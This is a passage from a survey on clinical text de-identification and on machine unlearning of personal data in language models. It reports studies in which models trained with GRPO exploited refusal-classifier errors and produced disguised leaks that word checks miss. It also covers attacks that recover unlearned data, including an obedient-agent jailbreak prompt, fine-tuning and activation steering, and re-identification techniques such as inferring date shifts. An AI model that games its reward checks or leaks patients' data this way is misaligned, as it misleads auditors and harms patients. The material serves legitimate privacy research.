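A detector with no label for occupations will leave part of "the only beekeeper in Holmwick" in place, even if it treats every name equally. Hellemans and colleagues' annotators marked 31 occupations and similar descriptions in the Antwerp notes. The detector trained on hospital data found 73% of this text, and the one trained on synthetic data found 48%. OpenAI Privacy Filter and a rule-based Belgian tool found none of it. The two physicians who annotated the notes also missed some of this text at first. Working independently, they marked 74% and 48% of what they later agreed on.

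Some test collections have no label for occupations. Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2021), in *De-identifying Australian Hospital Discharge Summaries*, report an F-measure of 99.2% on notes from two Sydney hospitals, using five labels: people, addresses, dates of birth, identification numbers, and phone or fax numbers. The team deliberately left other dates in the text because their researchers needed them. A detector could get the same score while leaving every occupation and date of admission in place.

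What someone can learn from such details depends on what else they know. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State, which gave the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician but no patient names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, the researcher matched 35 of them (43%) to one record each. That rate is high, but it applies to patients whose hospital stays had made the news, and most stays do not.

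Famous people are even easier to recognise. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with short texts about 20 celebrities. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, recognised the person in 73% of the texts. After the experimenters replaced the identifiers with invented ones, it recognised nobody at first, but with a better prompt it recognised the person in 69% of the texts. Guessing at random among the 20 would have been right 5% of the time. However, a language model's training data contains a great deal about celebrities and usually nothing about a private patient.

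*DIRI* (2024) uses the same idea to test de-identification tools on medical records. It uses a language model to try to match de-identified notes to patients. The notes come from the records of 21,311 people with heart failure in New York. Palacios and colleagues cite it as evidence that notes remain vulnerable even after strong tools have processed them.

The absolute risk of re-identification can be very small. Hellemans and colleagues describe an external audit of Philter at the University of California, San Francisco, which has used it on more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients. The auditors found no remaining identifiers in the 17 HIPAA categories other than dates. They estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients, or at most about 690 people, could be re-identified through dates. Osborne and colleagues write that most known re-identifications involved data that did not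 meet existing de-identification standards. However, Ford and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for free text, consider the remaining risk hard to quantify.

Dates pose a risk because hospitals often shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days instead of deleting them. This preserves the time between events, but also the weekly pattern of the notes. In Antwerp, 91% of the notes were written from Monday to Friday. If the shifted notes of a frequent patient almost never fall on a Wednesday or Thursday, those days probably correspond to the original weekend. An attacker can then rule out about six of every seven possible shifts. A detector that checks dates one by one cannot find this pattern because no single date reveals it.

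### Traces of a record in a trained model

A model can also retain traces of a record whose identifiers were removed before training. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) tested this on a model trained to assign diagnosis codes to de-identified notes from MIMIC-III, a later edition of the US intensive-care database. It used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who has a note tries to tell whether it was in the model's training data. The attack had an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance.

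The attacker's advantage was 0.47. Advantage usually means the share of training notes that the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of other notes it wrongly labels as training notes, so guessing would give zero. The advantage fell when the researchers trained the model on fewer or shorter notes.

An advantage of 0.47 could mean that the attacker picks out 73.5% of the training notes and 26.5% of the others. If the attacker has 10,000 notes, 100 of which were used in training, the attack picks out about 74 training notes and 2,624 others, so it is right about fewer than 3% of the notes it picks. This is better than guessing, which would be right 1% of the time, but it gives little certainty about any one patient.

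The attacker must also already have the note, and learns only that the model was trained on it. Even that can be sensitive if, say, all the training notes came from an HIV clinic.

### Real identifiers among surrogates

Many de-identification tools replace the identifiers they find with realistic invented ones, called surrogates, instead of blanking them out. This method is known as hiding in plain sight. Suppose a tool with a recall of 98% processes notes containing 100 names. If it blanks out the 98 names it finds, the two it missed are obvious. If it replaces them with surrogates, a reader sees 100 names and can't easily tell which two are real. A name picked at random would be real 2% of the time.

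In 2020, researchers tested how well people could find the real identifiers left in two sets of 100 notes treated this way. Two of the four readers came from the institution that produced the notes, and two were outsiders. On average, they found 27% of the identifiers that the tool had missed, and 37% of the items they picked out were real. For patients' names, they found 23% of those missed, and 57% of the names they picked out were real, while the rest were surrogates. Readers from the institution found 32% of all missed identifiers, compared with 22% for outsiders.

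A 2019 experiment used a machine-learning model to help with the search. The researchers took 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, in which a tool had replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. They played the part of an attacker who had obtained the notes. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, whether real or surrogate, and trained a new detector on those marks. The attacker then ran the detector on the other half and looked by hand for identifiers it had missed.

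This is called a parrot attack because the attacker imitates the defender. It works because detectors trained in similar ways miss similar things. Suppose the hospital's tool recognises "Mrs Lindqvist" but not "LINDQVIST,K". It replaces names in the first form with surrogates and leaves any real names in the second form in the released notes. The attacker's detector also learns to recognise the common form and misses the rare one, so the names it misses are more likely to be real. If each detector missed names at random, the attacker could not use the misses of one to infer what the hospital's tool had missed.

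The attack identified 211 of the 310 real identifiers that the tool had missed (68%), but also wrongly flagged 191 surrogates as real. It found a larger share than the human readers did in 2020, but the notes were different, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

How well surrogates hide a miss also depends on how the tool chooses them. Most tools use the same surrogate for a person throughout a note. If a note mentions Mrs Lindqvist six times and the tool catches five, the reader sees "Mrs Berg" five times and "Mrs Lindqvist" once. Anyone who knows how the tool works can tell which name is real. Osborne and colleagues simulated this for tools that miss one identifier in 1,000, and 27.1% of the notes revealed a real identifier. Notes in their main collection contain about 400 important identifiers each, so the chance of at least one miss in a note is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%.

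One proposed method reuses the previous surrogate half the time and otherwise picks a new one. The resulting note contains several invented names, some of them repeated, so the real name can pass for another surrogate. In simulation, this lowered the share of notes that revealed a real identifier from 27.1% to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, the share fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%. The simulation counts a note as safe unless the real identifier appears more often than the most repeated surrogate, so it does not account for a reader who knows something else about the patient.

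A real name in a language model's output does not have this protection. The hospital's model learned from the original notes, so nobody has hidden the names it repeats among surrogates. The patients it invents provide some accidental cover. In Lukas and colleagues' experiments, most of the personal data in the filtered output was not in the training data. But an attacker can question the model repeatedly and include what they already know about a patient in the prompt, whereas someone reading a released set of notes has only one fixed text. If the hospital blanks out everything its detector flags, it also removes most of the invented names, which leaves little cover for any real names the detector missed.

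### What another model can find

An auditor can also use the patterns in a detector's misses by checking its work with a different kind of model. Palacios and colleagues did this almost by accident when their LLMs flagged 414 items in the Texas notes that the annotators had not marked, which the scorer counted as false alarms. The team asked an expert to judge 49 of these items from the ten notes with the largest disagreement. All 49 were real identifiers, including operating room codes and abbreviated hospital names.

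Marking the same terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall with the basic instructions then fell from 0.972 to 0.847, because the corrected marks included local terms that both the model and the annotators had missed. The effect in the other 90 notes would probably be smaller, since the team had chosen the ten where the models and annotators disagreed most. But the expert reviewed only items that some model had flagged, so identifiers that every model missed are still uncounted.

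Of the misses by the four best LLMs, 20.3% were common to all four, and these were mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers. At least one of the four found each of the other items, so a second model can recover many of the first one's misses.

Once the instructions listed the local categories, however, extra models added little. In the ten re-marked notes, naming those categories raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall from 0.847 to 0.980. Combining the answers of several models raised it only to 0.986, at six times the cost and with more false alarms. The team had developed the instructions on these notes, which biases the comparison towards better instructions. Even so, an auditor with time for only one improvement should probably read some of the output and add the kinds of data the detector missed to its instructions.

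## Experiments in which one detector both trains and grades

The secrets a detector misses distort the results more when the same detector both guides the unlearning and grades it. Suppose the hospital's model can reproduce 1,000 secrets from the notes, and a detector finds 900 of them. The engineers train the model until it no longer produces any of the 900, then run the same detector over the new output, and it flags nothing. The hospital reports that leakage has fallen by 100%, but the model can still reproduce 100 secrets, so the true fall is 90%.

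The detector's recall falls from 0.9 before training to zero afterwards, because training has removed everything it could find. Correcting its count with the old recall does not help, because zero divided by 0.9 is still zero.

Training rarely removes everything it targets, so a more general version is useful. Let r be the detector's recall before training, s the share of the flagged secrets that training removes, and g the share of the missed secrets that disappear along with them. Then

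fraction of leaks remaining, by the detector's count = 1 − s

fraction of leaks really remaining = r × (1 − s) + (1 − r) × (1 − g).

If the detector finds 90% of the leaks (r = 0.9) and unlearning removes 95% of those (s = 0.95) but none of the ones it missed (g = 0), the detector's count falls to 5% of its original level while 14.5% of the leaks remain. If unlearning removes the same share of missed leaks as of detected ones (g = s), the two figures agree whatever the recall. Using one detector to both train and grade therefore overstates the unlearning unless forgetting spreads fully to the secrets the detector missed.

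The formula assumes that a secret either disappears or stays as it was, but training can also change its form. For example, the model might lose 600 of the 900 flagged secrets and output the other 300 as initials or descriptions, which the detector does not flag. The count is again zero, but 400 secrets remain, including the 100 the detector overlooked from the start. The hospital could have anticipated those 100 by measuring the detector's recall on its own notes beforehand, but not the 300 reworded ones, because they only took that form during training.

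### Secrets that the detector never found

Lukas and colleagues ran into the problem of overlooked secrets when they tested scrubbing, which means removing personal data from the training text before the model learns from it. Unlearning happens after training, but the detector has the same two jobs in both. They ran two NER taggers, Flair and Presidio, over cases from the European Court of Human Rights, masked every item the taggers flagged, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the masked text. They then used the same taggers to list the personal data in the original text and to find personal data in the model's output.

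| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right item picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

The 0% for scrubbing is nearly built into the method. The share extracted is

items on both lists / items on the training list,

where the training list holds everything that the taggers found in the original text, and the other list everything they found in the output. Scrubbing deletes exactly what the taggers find. The model could therefore learn an item on the training list only if the taggers caught it in one sentence and overlooked it in another. It might also know the item from its earlier training, but the team excluded whatever the public GPT-2 could already produce. A name that the taggers missed everywhere is not on the training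 list, so it cannot count as a leak however often the model prints it.

The last row of the table does not depend on the taggers' lists. It comes from a membership inference attack like the one on the MIMIC-III model. The attacker trains other models on similar text and compares how well they and the target model predict a sentence. The AUC (another name for AUROC) shows that after scrubbing, the attacker still ranks a random training sentence above a random outside sentence 82% of the time, so the model retains a good deal about the cases.

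The AUC does not show that the missed names leak. The attack works on whole sentences, and the facts of a case could be enough to identify a training sentence even with every name masked. The AUC shows only that the 0% does not prove the records are completely gone.

Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same NER model for both jobs, because they had no large annotated collection, and they call their results a lower bound on leakage. They cite a study in which taggers trained on annotated court cases found 84% to 93% of the personal data, and a tagger without such training found 77%. If the NER model missed 7% to 23% of the items, and the scrubbed model reproduced those at the unprotected model's rate of 23%, then roughly 1.6% to 5.3% of all the personal data would leak despite the measured 0%. The 3% for differential privacy is within that range, so the experiment doesn't show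 which protection leaks less. The true figure for scrubbing would be lower if the NER model mostly missed rare names, because the team found that an item occurring half as often leaks about half as often.

A better check may have been possible. People had already marked the personal data in 1,268 of the court's cases. The team found this set too small for training a model with differential privacy, but grading needs far fewer records than training. The team could have tested the scrubbed model by known-secret matching, using the names that people had marked but the taggers had missed.

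A later paper, *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the design and edits a model after training. The researchers take sentences that contain a tagged name, place or nationality and swap that item for another, so that "arrested in Berlin" becomes "arrested in New York". Comparing the model's behaviour on the two versions shows which internal connections matter most for producing the right item. The researchers then disable the connections that rank in the top few per cent for all three types. In a medium-sized GPT-2, the share of the training set's personal data that the model leaked fell from 8.5% to 1.2%. The researchers used Flair to choose the sentences, supply the list of true items and scrub the data for a comparison model. They put Flair's accuracy at about 86%.

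Their edits disable general pathways instead of particular strings, so they might well suppress names that Flair missed. But the evaluation cannot show whether they did, because it uses Flair's own tags as the ground truth.

The method of Boutet and Magnana could reteach the model a name that the NER model missed. After resetting part of the model, the method repairs the damage by hiding random words in the training text and training the model to predict them. It never hides words on the list of things to forget, but a missed name is not on that list, so the model can learn it again during the repair. Their test on books counted only listed words, so relearning an unlisted name would not affect the result. A second pass cut the remaining predictions of listed words from 60,000 to 30,000, but the model predicted the rarest of them slightly more often than before. Boutet and Magnana attribute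 this to the model having fewer words left to choose from, which would apply equally to rare names that were not on the list.

### Early evidence on training against an automatic score

The idea that training can push output into a classifier's blind spots predates its application to unlearning. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues tried several ways of making a language model write less offensive text. They scored the output with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and asked people to rate it. The automatic scores improved a great deal, but after the strongest interventions, people often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high toxicity ratings. Those disagreements were false alarms, the opposite of a missed leak, but the cause is similar. Once training has removed text that a classifier labels correctly, a larger share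 of what remains is text that it mislabels.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such a gap grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a model that scores answers. One large reward model took the place of human judgement, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The team then optimised a language model's answers against a small one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For the simplest method, which is to generate many answers and keep the best-scoring one, the large model's score followed

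true score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. If unlearning behaves in the same way, the first part of a fall in a shared detector's count is mostly real and the later part less so. Whether people's judgements would have followed the same curve is less certain, since the "true" score also came from a model.

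### Rewarding a model for avoiding listed words

One way to train a model against a detector is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. A reward function scores every answer, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

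Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Suppose two of eight answers avoid a forbidden name and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two get an advantage of about 1.7 and the six about −0.6. An answer that avoids the name gets the same advantage whether the model has forgotten the person, refused to answer, changed the subject, or described the person in words the reward function does not check.

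If all eight answers to a question score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A secret can therefore also remain in the model because the model never wrote it during training.

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) use GRPO with a word list in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. In their method, PURGE, they first ask the model questions about a famous person. GPT-4 extracts names and concepts from the answers, and after a manual check they keep the 50 that best describe the person. An answer scores 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise.

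The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, this is

p after T steps ≤ (1 − ηε)^T × p at the start,

where p is the probability that an answer contains a listed item, η is the step size and ε limits how far one update can move the model. If ηε were 0.01, p would fall to at most 5% of its original value after 300 steps. (The full version allows for a floor that p may not fall below.) But the guarantee covers only p. A description of the person that uses none of the listed items is outside it, so even a perfect proof would be about the detector's count and not about leakage.

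As evidence that the guarantee holds in practice, Zaradoukas and colleagues show that the average reward rose during training when the target was Stephen King. The training is designed to raise this reward, and the rise shows that the model used the listed words less. They also tested the method on RWKU, a benchmark of questions about famous people that does not use the word list. The score for answering questions about the person fell by about a fifth, from 0.523 to 0.422, and from 0.601 to 0.481 under adversarial prompts.

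### Four rewards and what a benchmark missed

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, give the best view so far of what different rewards do to a model. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with four rewards:

- The word-matching reward gives 1 to an answer that contains none of PURGE's listed items and 0 to any other.
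- The anti-refusal reward adds a bonus to the word check if a refusal classifier judges that the model has not refused.
- The rubric reward gives 0 to refusals. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-nano, reads the other answers and gives full marks to those that say something useful about the wider topic without revealing anything about the person.
- The refusal reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal.

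The aim was for a model to answer with related general information. For example, a model asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style would talk about martial arts in general. The larger models almost never did this unprompted, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The team therefore gave the models a short round of ordinary training on such answers before GRPO.

After training, another LLM, GPT-5.6-luna, labelled each model's answers to 60 held-out questions per person. The labels can overlap, so an answer that avoids the question but offers general information counts as both a broad answer and avoidance. The table gives the median over ten people for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. Before unlearning, the median share of answers that leaked was 1.00 at both sizes.

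| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score, 3B | Leaking answers, 3B | Useful broad answers, 3B | Refusal or avoidance, 3B | Change in RWKU forget score, 7B | Leaking answers, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching | −0.316 | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.733 | −0.164 | 0.500 |
| Anti-refusal | −0.217 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 0.325 | −0.194 | 0.367 |
| Rubric | −0.218 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.825 | −0.136 | 0.017 |
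| Refusal | −0.261 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 1.000 | −0.036 | 0.067 |

All four rewards lowered the benchmark's forget score at 3 billion parameters. The anti-refusal and rubric rewards lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, but the anti-refusal model leaked in 45% of its answers and the rubric model in fewer than 2%. The model trained with the refusal reward refused or avoided almost every question. At 7 billion parameters, the word-matching model scored slightly better on the benchmark than the rubric model, though it leaked in half of its answers.

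Balbastre and colleagues do not report how many of those leaking answers would have passed the word check. At 7 billion parameters, the median share of answers that leaked under the word-matching reward was 0.50, while the median share that mentioned the person by name, alias or misspelling was 0.35. Both had been 1.00 before unlearning, so some answers now seem to reveal facts about the person without the name, which fits the idea of disguised leaks. But the difference between two medians over ten people does not reliably show how many answers did this, and some of the leaks may be listed words that the training had not yet eliminated.

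The evidence of exploitation is more direct for the refusal classifier. One of the smaller models, trained with the anti-refusal reward, answered a question about Karl Marx with an apology and several sentences about the rules it must follow as an AI. The classifier scored this refusal as a non-refusal. Under the refusal reward, the largest model answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting technique with "This method is transformative," which the classifier wrongly scored as a refusal. Training had exploited the classifier's errors in both directions. A personal-data detector is a different kind of tool, but GRPO would reward its errors in the same way.

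The rubric reward's result calls for some caution because its judge and the auditor are both OpenAI models, and their instructions define a leak and a useful broad answer in similar terms. The team also used the rubric judge to decide when to stop preliminary training for all four rewards, which may have favoured the rubric reward. These links are very unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 0.50 and 0.017, but the 0.017 may be too low. The team trained only one model per person, size and reward, and always took the model's most likely answer, so leaks that appear only in some random samples would not count.

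The ten targets were public figures, from Confucius to Serena Williams, rather than patients. Such people appear in thousands of places in a model's training data, and the model can give a useful answer about acting or tennis without naming them. A request for Mrs Lindqvist's phone number has no equally useful general answer, and a hospital might be content with a model that always refuses it. But the benchmark score barely differed between a model that leaked and one that did not, and that finding does carry over to the hospital.

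### Rewards designed around exploitation

A reward's design can also encourage disguised leaks. DeMem, a 2023 method that Zaradoukas and colleagues describe, rewards a model for writing text that is dissimilar to the original but keeps its meaning. This makes sense for preventing a model from copying copyrighted passages, but for a patient, the meaning is often what needs to stay private. A model that changes "HIV positive" to "living with the virus that causes AIDS" earns the reward and still discloses the diagnosis, and a grader that measured the same similarity would record an improvement.

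*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts. GRASP is an anonymiser, not an unlearning method. It trains a small model with GRPO to rewrite people's online comments so that a reader cannot infer attributes such as their age, income or occupation. In one of the paper's examples, a remark that rent takes up most of the writer's pay, which suggests a low income, becomes a general statement that housing can be expensive.

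During training, a frozen copy of the starting model plays the attacker and guesses the attributes. The privacy part of the reward is

0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of the guesses).

If the attacker makes a confident guess (0.8) about one of four attributes, the rewrite scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.585. The guess lowers the score whether or not it is correct. If only correct guesses counted, the model could get a full score by rewording a clue just enough to mislead this attacker, even though a stronger one might still infer the attribute. A rewrite gets a reward of −1 if it loses too much of the original's meaning, or if it is less than half or more than twice as long. Without the length rule, the model learned to produce nearly empty text.

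The argument for penalizing wrong guesses is sound, but Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's experiment offers little support for it. They report that a much stronger attacker, the language model GLM-5, correctly inferred 37.7% of the attributes in a set of difficult texts after training with their reward, which includes the penalty, and 43.0% after training with a reward that counted only correct guesses. But the first figure comes from the third round of rewriting and the second from the second round. Within the same round, the two rewards give similar results on these texts. The attacker inferred 43.6% of the attributes with the penalty and 43.0% without it in the second round, and 37.7% with it and 39.5% without it in the third.

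The evaluation is more convincing than the reward because GLM-5, rather than the attacker used in training, graded the result. The team repeated the grading with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and GRASP scored better than the best earlier method of its kind with all three graders. GLM-5 inferred 78% of the attributes in the difficult texts before rewriting and still inferred 33% after five rounds of it.

### Whether forgetting spreads to what the detector missed

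A defender of shared detectors could reply that training on 900 secrets may also weaken the other 100. A model that learns not to complete "Patient:" with one name might stop completing it with any name. In the formula, g may then be close to s.

Some evidence supports this. When Szep and colleagues tested the model on names left out of the unlearning, it gave the correct name only once. PrivUn, a study of attacks on unlearned models, also separates a known forget set from an unknown one. If several types of personal data pass through common pathways, as Hughes and colleagues suppose, disabling those pathways should affect names that nobody listed.

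A test that withholds names at random doesn't measure whether forgetting spreads to the names a detector misses, though. Randomly withheld names resemble the names used for training, whereas a detector misses initials, misspellings, local abbreviations and certain groups' names. Suppose 900 of 1,000 secrets are plain and 100 are disguised, and that forgetting spreads to 95% of the withheld plain secrets but only 10% of the disguised ones. If a researcher withholds 200 secrets at random, about 180 will be plain and 20 disguised, so forgetting will spread to about 171 + 2 = 173 of them, or 86.5%. If the researcher instead uses a detector to choose what to unlearn, and it misses exactly the 100 disguised secrets, forgetting will spread to only 10 of them and 90 will remain.

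The 10% is invented. The real figure could be higher, because initials may depend on the same memory as the full name, so that removing one would weaken the other. It could also be negative, because *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* found that retraining a model without the data it had leaked can expose other people's data. None of these studies unlearned the data a detector had found and then used a complete list to count how much of the data it had missed was still there. Until someone does this, a hospital has no good reason to assume that g is close to s.

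### How independent a held-out detector is

The obvious remedy is to grade with a second detector, which works better the more of the first detector's misses it finds. Suppose two candidates each have a recall of 0.9 on the original 1,000 leaks. One makes its errors independently of the first detector, so it finds 810 of the 900 leaks that the first detector found and 90 of the 100 that it missed. The other makes errors similar to the first detector's, and finds 880 of the 900 but only 20 of the 100. After training has removed the 900, the independent detector's count falls from 900 to 90, which is the correct drop of 90%. The similar detector's count falls from 900 to 20, so the hospital reports a drop of 98%.

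Detectors with different names or makers can still make the same errors. If Lukas and colleagues had scrubbed with Flair and graded with Presidio, the two tools would still have had training data in common. Their Flair tagger was trained on OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of news, conversation and web text, and Presidio's default tagger relies on spaCy, whose standard English models are trained on the same collection. The same concern applies to LLM judges, since Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both steering and grading, with different instructions, and Balbastre and colleagues used two models from one company. GRASP's three graders come from different developers, which is better, but they could all agree on a ranking and still miss the same clues.

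A grader that was not used in training can still be a poor one. RWKU's forget score was not part of any of the four rewards, but it failed to separate the models that leaked from those that did not. A grader has to be kept out of training and also be sensitive to the leaks that are likely to survive it.

A held-out detector also loses its independence if engineers keep consulting it during training, even if it is never used in the reward. Suppose they save 20 checkpoints, each with 100 remaining secrets, and keep the one in which a held-out detector with a recall of 0.9 finds the fewest. If the counts differ only by chance, the lowest will typically be about 84 instead of 90, which is a small error. If the checkpoints differ in how they write names, the engineers will tend to pick the one whose leaks the detector is worst at recognising, and the error can be much larger.

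The hospital can check a pair of detectors before it trains anything. It takes notes in which people have marked the identifiers, picks out the identifiers that the steering detector missed, and counts how many of them the second detector finds. Capture-recapture cannot replace this step, because it assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent, which is what the hospital needs to check. If the second detector finds only 20 of 100 missed identifiers, a low count from it after unlearning is weak evidence that few secrets remain. The count is more informative about overlooked secrets if the detector finds 90, but not necessarily about disguised ones, which do not appear in the original notes.

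## Attack studies of models that have been through unlearning

A second detector can catch leaks that the first missed, but only if they appear in the text it reads. A model can also retain personal data that it doesn't output under ordinary sampling. Researchers have often recovered a good deal of this data by attacking models after unlearning.

### Why clean output does not prove that the data is gone

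A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one, usually one of the most likely. The text shows only the chosen tokens. Suppose the hospital's model has written "Mrs Lindqvist's phone number is 555-01", and the correct next digit is 4. Before unlearning, the model gives the 4 a probability of 0.97. A model that was not trained on her notes gives each digit about 0.1. After unlearning, the hospital's model gives the 4 a probability of 0.001 and each of the other nine digits 0.111. It will almost never print the right number, but anyone who can see the ten probabilities can tell which digit the unlearning made less likely.

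A sample of outputs can also miss a rare leak by chance. If a secret appears in one of every 10,000 outputs on average, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 outputs won't contain it. A prompt that mentions the patient can make the model far more likely to reveal the secret.

### What access the attacks need

The simplest attacks require only prompting. The attacker can reword a question, put a few answered examples in front of it (few-shot prompting), or add facts about the patient from elsewhere. Other attacks require training the model further. Anyone can do this if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service for models whose weights they keep private. A person who has the weights can also read the probability of every token, or alter the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer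 passes to the next.

An attack that works on one unlearning method can fail on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tried several attacks on models that had unlearned general knowledge, such as facts about famous people. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one. Training Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about 30 people lowered its score from 0.794 to 0.456, but a prompt telling it to play an absolutely obedient agent raised the score to 0.805. The same prompt failed on a model that had unlearned those people through gradient ascent, lowering its score from 0.274 to 0.157. Altering that model's activations raised the score to 0.538, so an auditor who had tried only the obedient-agent prompt would have wrongly passed it.

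### Enron data after 19 unlearning methods

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on personal data. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on news articles and on personal data from the Enron corpus, a set of about 500,000 emails from an American energy company that a US regulator made public. They wrote the personal data as question-and-answer pairs, each about a named person's email address or similar detail. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to the model. Because developers rarely have a complete list of the data to be forgotten, the team used only part of the personal data for unlearning (the known forget set) and held back the rest (the unknown forget set). For comparison, they retrained a reference model on the news articles alone.

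The team attacked each model with direct questions and few-shot prompts, and by fine-tuning it on 50 examples before asking again. The table gives the share of known items recovered for five methods that received 20% of the personal data. The last column is a score for answering questions about the news, where higher is better.

| Model | Direct question | Few-shot prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
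|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53% | 29.94% | 60.60% | 27.35 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 4.95% | 13.14% | 26.69 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.49% | 54.27% | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.24% | 56.83% | 23.78 |
| DPO | 0.00% | 30.61% | 65.98% | 9.97 |
| Random mapping | 30.73% | 38.05% | 25.85% | 29.09 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.32% | 8.35 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes the listed answers less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does much the same but limits how far the model can drift. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to give another answer, such as "I don't know", instead of the listed one. Random mapping trains it on answers that belong to other people. RMU disrupts the model's activations on text from the forget set.

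A hospital with a complete list of secrets would not need a detector, but checking gradient ascent with direct questions would still have misled it. Leakage under direct questions fell by 97%, from 14.53% to 0.49%, yet fine-tuning then brought back about 54% of the items. Direct questions also greatly understate how much the original model had memorized, since fine-tuning raised that model's leakage rate from 14.53% to 60.60%.

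The 54% would be hard to interpret without the retrained reference model, because fine-tuning can produce correct answers in other ways. The examples could teach a model how Enron formed its addresses, which would let it guess some of them from people's names. Llama may also have read the public Enron emails in its original training. The reference model went through the same kind of attack and gave 13.14% of the items, so roughly that many successes need no memory from the fine-tuning that unlearning was meant to undo. A rough measure of how much of the memory survived is

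(unlearned model − reference) / (original model − reference),

with all three rates taken after the attack. For gradient ascent this is (54.27 − 13.14) / (60.60 − 13.14), or 87%. That comparison is not quite fair, because the attack on the gradient-ascent model made ten passes over the 50 examples, while the attacks on the original and reference models made three. The attack on the NPO model also made three, and the same formula gives 92%. The baseline also changes how RMU looks. Its 18.32% is only about five percentage points above the reference, though the method badly damaged the model's ability to answer questions about the news.

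Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery rate after fine-tuning is unstable and depends on the examples. The DPO model gave more answers after the attack than the original model did, even though unlearning cannot have added memories. Random mapping's rate rose from 25.85% to 65.12% when the team added a step meant to protect the model's other knowledge. Small differences between methods therefore mean little. The overall pattern is clearer. For 15 of the 19 methods, the rate after fine-tuning was more than 50 percentage points above the rate for direct questions.

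A comparison of activations suggests why. After NPO, the activations stayed almost identical to the original model's until layer 24 of 28, so the method had mostly changed the last steps before the output. The team also designed a method that pulls the activations from layer 20 onwards back towards those of the model before any fine-tuning. After this method was applied, fine-tuning recovered 34.14% of the known items, and the news score was 27.70. This is a much better compromise than RMU, but the recovery rate is still well above the reference.

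### Equal results on known and unknown data

Gradient ascent had almost the same effect on data it was not applied to (the unknown items) as on data it was applied to (the known items). Direct questions recovered 0.49% of the known items and 0.43% of the unknown ones, and after the fine-tuning attack the rates were 54.27% and 54.68%. The simplest explanation is that the model had stopped answering this kind of question, whoever the person was. The result bears on whether forgetting spreads to secrets that a steering detector misses, although the team did not choose the unknown items for being hard to detect.

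The two groups differed in a second test, on the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent and fine-tuning, the model produced 26.19% of the known items and 8.82% of the unknown ones. There were only about 84 known items, so if the attack's examples came mainly from that group, those examples could account for much of the gap.

Forgetting in the Enron test spread most to items that would have changed the model's weights in similar ways during training (a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent). Whether two people had emailed each other made no difference. For one well-connected person, the effect went in the wrong direction. The team measured forgetting by

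log(probability before unlearning) − log(probability after),

and this person's address scored −3.74. With natural logarithms, the address had become about 42 times as likely, so unlearning can make other people's data easier to extract, just as retraining can.

### A membership test that failed

The team also tried Min-K, a common membership inference test that examines the least probable tokens in a passage, on the theory that text from the training data contains fewer very improbable tokens. Its AUC was 0.436 for the original model and 0.424 after unlearning, both worse than chance. The test had therefore failed even on the original model, which had certainly trained on the data, and an auditor who saw only the second figure might have mistaken that failure for evidence of unlearning.

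Chen and colleagues object that Min-K tests whether a whole passage was in the training data, not whether the model can produce one phone number. That is a fair reason not to rely on Min-K here, but it doesn't rule out all membership tests. The one that Lukas and colleagues used on court cases worked well on their unprotected model. An auditor should first check that the chosen test works on the original model.

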